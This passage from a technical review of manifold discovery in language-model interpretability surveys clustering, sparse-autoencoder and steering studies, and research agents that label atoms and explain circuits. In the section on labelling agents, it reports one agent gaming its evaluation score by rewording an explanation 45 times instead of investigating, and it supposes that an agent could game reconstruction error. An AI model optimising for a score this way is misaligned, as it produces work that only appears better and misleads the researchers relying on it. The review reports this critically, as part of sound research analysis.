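| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 | Several subspaces added together |

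SMixAE loses accuracy for two reasons. It passes the activation through a function that shrinks negative values, which distorts shapes that extend in both directions from the origin. It also selects experts across a whole batch, so one activation may get too many experts while another gets too few. Correcting both makes it work much like the vanilla block-sparse featurizer. Francel had already reported that the original version failed on this kind of task.

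MFA has the problem from the hot Friday example. It reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of regions, and no average of four contributions equals their sum. Giving each combination of shapes its own region would take about 10.7 million regions. But the subspaces MFA learned were still useful. For each activation, Fel and colleagues picked the few subspaces that fitted best, calculated all their coordinates together by least squares, and added up the results. They call this a heuristic because it abandons the assumption the mixture was trained on.

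The test again favours methods that assume sums, and the four shapes in each point have equal average size, so no concept dominates. MFA would have the advantage on data made of separate clouds, each with its own directions of variation. The scores show that MFA cannot separate concepts of equal size that occur together, but they don't measure how often language models produce such activations. The residual stream is itself a sum, which favours methods that assume sums. But a large contribution from the current word could make the activations cluster, and MFA's results on places suggest that the clusters carry useful information.

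### Methods without a dictionary

Plain clustering is the simplest version of the mixture assumption. The k-means algorithm chooses a set of centres and assigns each activation to the nearest one, so as to minimise

Σ ‖x − μ_c(x)‖²

where μ_c(x) is the centre assigned to x. It returns groups with no directions inside them. Applied to activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it separates verbs, nouns and place names with only 64 clusters, and smaller clusters pick out uses of a single word. Replacing an activation with a cluster's centre can also change how the model continues a text. But a cluster gives no position on a curve. Clustering is better suited to providing a starting point, as it does for MFA, whose training begins from k-means centres.

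Mining via Activation Geometry, a method from July 2026, looks for a concept by asking about it. It puts the same question before every input, such as whether an object could be found in a desert, and measures the change in the activation:

m(Q | p) − m(p)

Here p is the input, Q is the question, and m is the activation at a chosen point in the model. The changes can often be summarised as a single direction, which can be used to steer the model's decisions, although some concepts fit this description better than others. The method needs no labelled examples, but a person still has to choose the variable by choosing the question, so it cannot reveal a concept that nobody has thought to ask about.

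### The methods compared

| Method | Assumed structure | Unit returned | Tested on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Each activation comes from one region | A centre and a ten-dimensional subspace | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | Several equally strong concepts at once |
| Neighbor distance minimization | Perpendicular subspaces make up the whole space | A subspace | GPT-2, models with about 2 billion parameters | More concepts than the subspaces can hold separately |
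| Bilinear autoencoder | Products of coordinates are a sparse sum of patterns | A quadratic latent and its subspace | Qwen 3.5 (0.8B) | Cross terms between concepts; unstable latents |
| SMixAE | A few small autoencoders contribute to each activation | An expert with a few coordinates | Language models, synthetic shapes | Shapes distorted by the treatment of negative values |
| k-means clustering | Each activation belongs to one group | A centre | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No position within a group |
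| Mining via Activation Geometry | A question shifts the activation along the concept | Usually one direction per question | Language models | Concepts nobody asks about |

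## How to judge a manifold without an answer key

Methods that search without labels return candidate shapes, but there is no list of a real model's true manifolds to check them against. Calling a candidate the temperature manifold, for example, makes four claims: the shape is in the activations, the search would find it again, it represents temperature, and the model uses it. Each claim needs its own test. Kumar and colleagues found that, for arithmetic, even a correct label did not help predict whether the model used a shape. The output depended on 41% of the shapes belonging to the labelled quantity and 42% of the inherited ones.

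### Curves that appear in noise

PCA can produce a smooth curve from data that have no special shape. Suppose a concept has 150 values, and the average activation takes a random step in thousands of dimensions from each value to the next. The principal components of such a random walk are known to be cosine waves, which *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) cites as a reason for caution. Component n explains about 6/(π²n²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first two form a smooth U when plotted against each other, and the third adds a ripple.

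Six principal components capture 91% of the variance in this walk. The widely accepted curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku also needed six, to capture 95%. A smooth curve that fits into a few dimensions therefore shows little more than that neighbouring values have similar activations, and the case for Haiku's curve rests on the intervention experiments.

Neuroscientists call these wave patterns in PCA components phantom oscillations. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies networks trained on nuclear physics, they can come from noise, from smoothness along a continuum or from small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn neuroscientists that the pattern PCA finds need not match the most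 intuitive explanation.

Some structure can't come from smoothness alone. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, the network's representations of proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones, which puts consecutive numbers far apart. A closed ring of months is also better evidence than an open curve, because a random walk from January to December would usually end far from where it began.

Held-out data can rule out sampling accidents. The researcher fits the curve to half of the inputs and checks whether the other half falls on it. But if the topics of the texts drift slowly from year to year, both halves will contain that drift and the curve it produces.

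To find out whether a shape is more than this, researchers compare it with a null baseline, which is what the same procedure gives when the structure in question is absent. The result depends on what the baseline preserves. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three baselines to judge a steering direction computed by averaging the differences between paired activations:

- random directions in the whole activation space;
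- random directions within the eight leading principal components;
- the average of the same differences after flipping their signs at random.

The first is the easiest to beat, since most directions in a large space have little effect. The third removes the link to the label and keeps almost everything else, although *SteerCheck* warns that the resulting directions can still be aligned with the original one.

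*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses the easiest kind of check, comparing a proposed cylinder with one built from random directions. On Gemma-2B-IT, the loss varied by 6.05 along the proposed cylinder's axis and by 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for the random one. This is good evidence that the chosen directions matter but weak evidence for a cylinder, because other directions chosen with equal care might also have beaten random ones.

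Kumar and colleagues used two baselines. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept only directions that separated the true values better than 99% of the shuffles did. A random walk would pass this test because shuffling destroys its smoothness, so they also required a circle, helix or other named shape to explain the data about 150 times better than a cubic curve, which is smooth but does not repeat.

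An unsupervised search has no labels to shuffle as a baseline, and someone who looks at 2,000 plots and keeps the best three will probably find something attractive even in noise. The fairest baseline would be to run the entire search, including the choice of plots, on artificial activations with the same variances and correlations as the real ones but no other structure.

### Repeating the search

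Rerunning the search with a different random seed tests its stability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of individual atoms were shared between runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B. Top-k autoencoders were less stable than those trained with the standard sparsity penalty. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

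Stability also depends on how many atoms are active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of atoms were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run ranked a stable atom above an unstable one 87% of the time, so we may be able to estimate stability without repeating a compute-intensive search.

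A manifold can be more stable than its atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with synthetic data that separate runs can recover the same plane but split it into different atoms. Tests of manifold stability should therefore compare subspaces, or the shapes inside them. Agreement is still limited evidence, because every run shares the method's assumptions and can repeat the same mistake. For example, PCA gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is the U-shaped curve it produces from a random walk.

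Changing the training data is a harder test. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders for two text-embedding models on five different collections of text. Autoencoders trained on any two collections shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms, while the figure for PCA was mostly 0% and never above 15%. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 also had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 atoms.

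### The impossibility theorem

Better data and more runs cannot always settle which coordinates are right. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as an object's position.

Take two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and let the activation be x = z₁a + z₂b for two fixed directions a and b. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

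u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The same activation can be written as

x = u₁(a + b)/√2 + u₂(a − b)/√2

Rotating two independent standard normal factors, z₁ and z₂, gives new factors, u₁ and u₂, that are also independent and standard normal. This is because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. If z₁ is temperature and z₂ is time of day, u₁ and u₂ are meaningless mixtures of the two. Both descriptions produce exactly the same activations with the same frequencies, so we can't use unlabelled data to choose between them.

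The theorem also covers factors that are not normally distributed. If both factors are uniform, the points fill a square, and its corners would reveal a rotation. But the change of coordinates need not be a rotation. We can stretch each coordinate until it has a normal distribution, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The points still fill the same square evenly, but each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

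The theorem has four premises:

- The method sees only the observations, with no labels.
- There are at least two factors, they are independent, and each has a probability density.
- The process that turns factors into observations can be anything, so the scrambled version is as admissible as the original.
- The goal is to recover the individual factors and not merely the space they span.

Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not independent. But in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they point out that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that leads a method to the true factors. The method then depends on an assumption that has to be true of the data.

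"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested six existing methods for separating the factors that vary across images. The study trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six settings per method and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the study found no way to identify them without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. Anyone who runs an unsupervised search on a language model many times has the same difficulty choosing the best result.

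### What sparsity and blocks change

Sparsity can remove the ambiguity. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are never both non-zero, so every activation lies on one of two lines, along a or along b. In the rotated description, each of these points has two non-zero coordinates, and the sum of their absolute values is 41% larger. A method that penalises either the number of non-zero coordinates or this sum will therefore select the original description. The theorem doesn't apply here anyway, because a factor that is exactly zero much of the time has no probability density.

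Peng and colleagues prove a much more general version. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, that the directions differ enough for the coefficients to be recoverable, and that the data include a rich variety of activations for every combination of K directions. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary is at least as economical, except the same one with its entries reordered. A smaller dictionary could describe the same activations only if it used at least twice as many directions for some of them.

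Manifolds violate the third assumption. The two coordinates of a circle are active together, so if a model's concepts are circles, the data will not include combinations that take one coordinate from each of K different circles. Any two perpendicular axes in a circle's plane also describe the circle equally well.

Block-sparse featurizers leave this ambiguity in place, because they select whole blocks without fixing the axes inside them. If the search finds the right subspace, the shape inside it is fixed, because a circle remains a circle whichever axes are used, but its coordinates are still arbitrary. The theorem therefore still partly applies to block structure. Even the subspace is not guaranteed, since training sometimes splits one manifold between blocks or puts unrelated features in the same block. Two unrelated features with normal distributions in one block would be exactly the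 rotation example. A statistical test could show that the block contains two independent features, but not which directions they lie along.

### Choices that unlabelled data contain

Assumptions come from the data as well as the search method. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that unlabelled images still carry human supervision, because people decided what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to collect. An image search for "cup" mostly returns cups with their handles to the right, and tigers tend to appear in a few standard poses. Lao's examples include the DINO family of image models, which includes DINOv3. These models score higher on a standard classification test when their training data has more pictures centred on an object, and lower when the pictures are more generic.

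A model trained on few images of cups from the left might represent only part of the ring of orientations, and a search could then find only that part. The gap would come from photographers' habits. Lao writes about computer vision, but text also reflects what people chose to write and what developers chose to keep. The researcher then makes further choices, such as the layer, the number of active blocks and which plots to examine more closely.

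Lao doesn't object to such assumptions, and notes that some, such as the geometry of a scene, are not human biases. Lao proposes that researchers state how they selected their data and which parts of a method depend on which assumptions. For manifolds, this would help readers distinguish a shape that appeared under many settings from one that appeared only under particular ones.

### Finding the variable that orders the points

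A stable but unlabelled shape is a cloud of points with no preferred coordinates, so someone still has to find the variable that orders it. A ring of seven unlabelled points has seven places to start and two directions, so there are 14 ways to assign the days of the week in order. On a continuous curve, the spacing is also undetermined, because any strictly increasing function of position is another valid coordinate. This is how the years in GPT-2 could fit a logarithmic scale after failing to fit the ordinary one. A surface is even less determined, because its two coordinates can be mixed with each other, as in the rotation example.

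Automatic labels, such as "mentions of temperature", mostly predict when a block will be active. The name of a manifold also has to predict where on the shape each input will lie, which is harder.

The order of the points can mislead as well. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The car's position ranges over an interval with two ends, but the network represents it as a closed loop because the frames at the wall and at the goal have similar activations. A search that linked nearest neighbours would wrongly report a cyclic variable.

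Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the values in each task and used it to fit their curves, so they didn't face this problem. They list finding the coordinates without supervision as future work.

To test a proposed name for a manifold, the researcher writes new inputs, predicts where each should fall on it, and then computes the activations. Research agents can do much of this work too. The most useful inputs are those for which two possible names imply different positions. If a curve seems to represent temperature but could represent season, a sentence about a heatwave in January is more informative than a hundred more about hot summers.

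Sometimes no such inputs exist. In Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the operands determine every digit of the answer. Shapes for the answer's digits and carries could be read from the activations, but in all 217 cases tested they were inherited from other quantities, which good predictions on new sums would not have revealed.

### Steering along a curve

A shape can be correctly labeled and still play no part in the model's calculations. Karkada and colleagues showed that word frequencies in text are enough to produce a ring of months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to derive a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in large language models. Testing whether a model uses such a shape requires an intervention.

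Wurgaft and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. To represent the model's behaviour, they drew a second curve through the averages of its output probabilities.

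Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.999. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, and the correlation for ages fell from 0.999 to 0.36.

They then steered between every pair of values in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output probabilities p were from the nearest point q on the behaviour curve, using the distance −log Σ√(p_i q_i), which is zero when p and q are identical. They also worked backwards from a path along the behaviour curve, searching for activations that would produce those outputs, and measured how well the resulting path matched the activation curve.

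| Concept | Distance from natural outputs, steering along the curve | The same, steering in a straight line | Match of the backward path to the activation curve (R²) | Match of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* includes a demonstration in which the straight path from one weekday to another passes through activations where the most likely next words are not days.

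The backward search is more convincing than the steering comparison because it did not use the activation curve as a target. The steering comparison partly favours the curve by design. The curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate day, where the output is bound to look natural, and the straight line does not. A path of straight segments from each day's average to the next would be a fairer comparison. Bhalla and colleagues used segments of this kind to check whether their labelled manifolds affected Llama's output.

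Two further experiments provide evidence of different strength. In one, Llama processed a random walk on a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, and steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the column but not the row. The grid existed only in the prompt, so training data can't explain it. In the other, on the video of the car, the "behaviour" was a set of probabilities that the researchers calculated from the activations, so the close match between the two curves (a correlation of 0.99) means little. The predicted frames provide the independent evidence in that experiment. Straight-line steering gave a blurred or ambiguous car, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

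Interventions in general can also mislead, because changing an activation can trigger a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. An effect on the output therefore does not prove that the model normally works this way. Kumar and colleagues controlled for general disruption by comparing their interventions with changes to random subspaces of the same size, but they note that this control does not rule out a dormant pathway.

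### How Llama adds months

A model that stores the months on a circle could work out "six months after August" by turning half a circle from August. Small transformers trained on modular addition do something like this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does too, and found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

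They first looked for where the model does the calculation. They used distributed alignment search, which learns from labels which subspace to swap between prompts. At the last token of the prompt, just before the layer 18 MLP, they could replace the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and they could swap the answer instead. So the model combines the starting month and the number of months in that MLP. But at the same token, they could not reliably find a circle of months, weekdays or hours until layers 22 to 25.

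They then moved activations between different kinds of prompt. When they copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. In the other direction, an activation from "six months after August" made Llama complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month.

The best evidence comes from questions with different sums but the same answer. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but moving their activations into an addition prompt produced different numbers. Even on month questions that Llama got wrong, the correct sum was present in 63% of these tests, which suggests that many of its errors come from converting the sum into a month.

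Llama does use circles for the addition, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

This doesn't contradict the steering results. At layer 28, Llama has already turned the sum into a day or a month, and the circle there represents that answer. A circle also represents the starting month, at the token where the month appears. These circles show how the model encodes months before and after the calculation, and a researcher who inferred the method of calculation from them would have been wrong.

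A shape can be a good guide to an algorithm. It was for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model compares two curves by rotating one onto the other. But in both studies, the researchers established the algorithm by finding where the inputs are combined and intervening there. They also needed hypotheses that predicted different results, for example about whether 3 and 15 should be the same point. An unsupervised search over texts about months would probably find the ring of twelve first. If it also returned a circle of period 10, few people would think to connect it with months.

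The finding covers one model, three cyclic concepts and questions about counting forwards. The researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold to steer the answers with them alone, which they take as a sign that these circles may not fully override the rest of the calculation.

### Training a model towards a cleaner shape

If a model calculates with a shape, tidying the shape might improve the calculation. Todd and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, using both Feucht and colleagues' circles and the helix of character counts. They asked questions such as "What month is four months after June?" with up to 95 months to add. The unmodified model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was 36.3%.

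They fine-tuned the model without scoring its answers. Instead, training pulled the average layer-18 activation for each value towards its ideal position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They did this for both the starting month and the number of months to add. On the circle of period T, value v belongs at angle 2πv/T, so 3 and 8 share a position when T is 5. Training used only questions with sums up to 24, and the test went up to 96. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from the best ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

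They call this a "functional validation" of the earlier account of how Llama adds. Unlike a steering result, it shows that the account is good enough to improve the model. If the circles had nothing to do with the calculation, training on them alone would be unlikely to match training on the answers.

The fine-tuning result does not show that the tidier circles caused the improvement. Copying them into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain, so fine-tuning must have changed something important outside the targeted planes. For the helix, too, training produced large gains and copying produced almost none.

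The training target also gives the model labels, since placing June at the position for 6 supplies June's value. The gain could therefore come partly from the labels rather than the circles. Training on the same labels with a different arrangement of points, such as circles of period 12, would help separate the two explanations. The test can't be run on a manifold that nobody has named, because there would be no values to place on the ideal shape.

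## What research agents have done in interpretability

Research agents could take over much of the work of testing whether a proposed name fits a manifold, and they already do similar work on other parts of neural networks.

These systems differ in how much a person still decides. A labelling script always has a language model read texts that activate an atom and describe what they have in common, then scores the description. A hypothesis-testing agent also starts with an atom, neuron or attention head that a person has chosen, but it decides which experiments to run and when to change its explanation. An agent that chooses its subject makes those decisions too, starting with only a broad goal. Some systems fall in between, such as those where a person names a concept and the agent looks for the atom that represents it.

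### Scripts and agents that label atoms

Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, is a widely used labelling script. It scores each description in two ways. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which sentences activate the atom. In fuzzing, the model uses it to judge whether the words highlighted in a sentence are the ones that activate the atom.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 atoms in Gemma-2-2B by hand and rejected 19 of them. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven didn't mention that the atom mainly affects which word comes next, three were hard to read, and two were wrong. They then built a hypothesis-testing agent that could steer the model with the atom and write sentences to challenge its own explanation. On 27 atoms, the agent averaged 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Interpretability researchers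 who wrote their own descriptions scored 67.6%.

The researchers probably scored low because of a problem with the scoring. For example, one atom activates on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's description, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while a human description that covered all three phrases scored 59%. The language model doing the scoring seems to make more mistakes when a description includes qualifications, even correct ones.

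The agent adapted to this scoring. In one run it tested four theories about an atom, then reworded its explanation 45 times to gain about 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used steering because steering did not raise the score, even though it could have revealed an atom's effect on the output. An agent that searched for manifolds would also need a score, and a poor one could mislead it in the same way. For example, if the score were reconstruction error, the agent could do very well by tiling a circle with many atoms.

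### An agent that explains atoms and finds them

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system with one loop for explaining atoms and another for finding them. A supervising agent passes the user's request to whichever loop it needs. The explanation loop tests its own hypotheses about a single atom:

1. Start with a description of the atom, usually one written from the texts that activate it most.
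2. Write 12 prompts that should activate the atom if the description is right, and 12 similar prompts that should not.
3. Run the prompts through the model and record the atom's activity.
4. Score the description on seven measures. They include detection, fuzzing, a language model's rating, and the size of the difference in activity between the two sets of prompts.
5. Rank all the descriptions so far on each measure, average the ranks, and write a new description that addresses the weakest scores.

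The initial description of one atom in a Gemma 2 model was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The loop found that the atom responds to informal French, which happened to appear in discussions of technology. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the atom as polysemantic.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the loop's descriptions with a one-shot description from the same language model. After up to four rounds, a refined description ranked first for 64% of 1,600 atoms with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 atoms with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 atoms with Claude 4 Sonnet. They consider this a consistent improvement.

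However, there were four refined descriptions and only one original, so a refined one would rank first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. With Gemini at layer 17, the original ranked first 20.5% of the time and the descriptions from the four rounds ranked first 24.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 20% of the time, which is close to an even split. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than chance. The French example shows that the loop can correct a mistake, but these rates are not evidence that it usually helps. A fairer baseline would be the best of five one-shot descriptions.

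The discovery loop looks for atoms related to a concept that the user names, such as Spanish:

1. Write prompts in labelled groups, for example one group per language.
2. Record the activity of every atom on every prompt, then rescale the values so that a few very large ones do not dominate.
3. Reduce the data with PCA, link each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divide the resulting graph into communities of closely linked prompts.
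4. Test each atom statistically for higher activity in one group than in the others, and discard small differences.
5. Have a language model screen the remaining candidates, and pass the best ones to the explanation loop.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested the graph on 10,000 prompts in 20 languages. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one, to measure how well the communities matched the languages. The graph scored 0.315, compared with 0.130 for hierarchical clustering and 0.118 for k-means. On a smaller set of 17 languages, the default settings produced 271 communities and a score of only 0.024. When they searched for atoms specific to five language families, the statistical tests returned 8,353 candidates, of which the language model kept 69.

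The loop can also search neurons. In a small transformer trained to use few connections, it found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand as helping to close quotation marks in Python code. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks. The loop had put the two types in separate groups, so this neuron did not stand out.

### What the discovery loop would do to a circle

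This is the closest published design to an agent-run search for manifolds, but it would not find a manifold as it stands. It needs groups of labelled prompts, so someone has to name the concept before the search starts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

It also discards the order of the points. Suppose an agent wrote many prompts for each day of the week and the weekday circle dominated their activations. Prompts about Tuesday would be linked to each other and to some about Monday and Wednesday, so the graph would contain a ring. The next step would cut the ring into communities, and the statistical tests would look for atoms that are more active on one day than on the others. The loop would then return a list of atoms that each cover part of the circle, without their order. If the agent instead compared weekdays with unrelated text, it might find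 atoms that respond to all seven days, but it would not find the order of the days.

The explanation loop has a related limitation, because it summarises each prompt with one number, the activity of one atom. For a manifold, the agent would have to predict where on the manifold each prompt falls. An extended version could give the agent a block or a group of atoms and ask it to order prompts by position. It might predict, for example, that "very late on Tuesday" lies closer to Wednesday than "Tuesday" does. The score could be the correlation between the predicted and actual order.

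### Searching a dictionary of 131,072 atoms

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tests whether agents can find the best atom for a concept. Its 20 tasks cover concepts such as Portuguese, cats and earnings reports. The agent must choose one of 131,072 atoms from a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT. It can write texts, see which atoms they activate most, and measure candidates on more texts. A person supplies the concept, but the agent plans the search and decides when to stop.

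The benchmark compares the agent's atom with one chosen by experts, on texts the agent has not seen. There are three scores:

- Rank measures how high the atom stands among all atoms when the concept is present. If the agent's atom has average rank r and the expert's has r_e, the score is 100 × 2r_e/(r + r_e). An atom that ranks half as high as the expert's scores 67.
- Selectivity measures how well the atom's activity separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones such as English texts about Portuguese.
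- Steering measures how much adding the atom's direction makes the model's output express the concept, compared with no steering or a random direction, whichever gives the stronger effect.

These were the best results among ten agents:

| Measure | Best agent | Its score | Expert's atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Selectivity | Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | Grok 4.6 | 31.5 | 57.8 |
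| Average of all three | Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding atoms that respond to the right texts, but much worse at finding atoms that control the output. They had no steering tool during the search, so they had to judge an atom's effects from its activity alone. The evaluators also tuned the steering strength for the agents' atoms but used a preset strength for the experts', which makes the comparison slightly inconsistent.

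More searching did not reliably produce better choices. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per task and tested 32 atoms, while Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 texts, tested 80 atoms and had almost the same average score. Some of the worst results came from misreading good experiments. In one run, Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted an atom that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). In the cat task, however, it rejected a promising atom because the atom also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which showed that it was detecting the letters "cat".

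The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model capability, so newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would only mean finding one atom per concept. If the dictionary represented temperature with several atoms, each covering part of the range, the agent could submit only one of them.

### Explaining circuits

A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLPs that a model uses for a particular task. Automated methods can already find many of these parts, but people usually work out what each one does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the parts and 20 example prompts for each of six circuits that researchers had already explained. For each part, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and tested them by looking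 at what the part attends to, which words its output favours, and what happens when its output is replaced with its output on another prompt. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per part. A language model then grouped the parts by function.

They scored the explanations by asking another language model, GPT-5, to match them to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a one-shot baseline in which the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments. The researchers then found several reasons to distrust this scoring method.

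The published explanations may be incomplete, so an agent that gives a more accurate one could lose points. For example, one study called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The language model may also have memorised the answers. Without any experiments, Claude could list the heads in one of the six circuits, the one for indirect object identification, and explain what they do. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, and then fell sharply. Memory therefore can't account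 for the whole result, but may account for some of it.

Comparing final answers also leaves out how an agent reached them. The agent tested its ideas on new prompts, which the one-shot baseline could not do, but got no credit for this.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that does not need published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ), and separately those that decide what it passes on (OV), and define the distance between heads as

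distance = ½(change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

where each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. On this score, the experts' groupings beat the agent's average in all five circuits tested, and both beat random groupings. In four of the five, groupings that scored better also agreed more with the experts'. The score evaluates only the grouping, however, and an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

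Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs show what each of the 163 parts does. Their hypothesis-testing agent observes a part, proposes a role for it, writes code for an intervention to test this, and starts again if the test refutes the proposal. The table shows the results with four language models, as percentages:

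| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role, out of five | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Quality of the description | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Whole task identified correctly | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 parts have the same type of role, so always choosing that type would score 44%. The descriptions require more understanding, and even the best agent scored below 60% on them. The stronger models' initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations. Most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that failed, or left a hypothesis unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed.

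The agent could also explain parts of a model that had learned its task from ordinary text. On a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, it described 8 of 10 parts correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, it described 6 correctly and 3 partly correctly.

### Do tools that read activations help?

An agent can often learn a lot about a model just by changing the model's prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this without being told which behaviour to study. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters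 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

This agent chooses its own subject, but it explains behaviour in terms of the prompt and does not look inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues used its experiments to test whether looking inside would help. They gave a second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use one of three tools:

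- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the most active atoms and their labels;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation;
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another agent spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. The tools changed some answers, but the improvements and mistakes cancelled out. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

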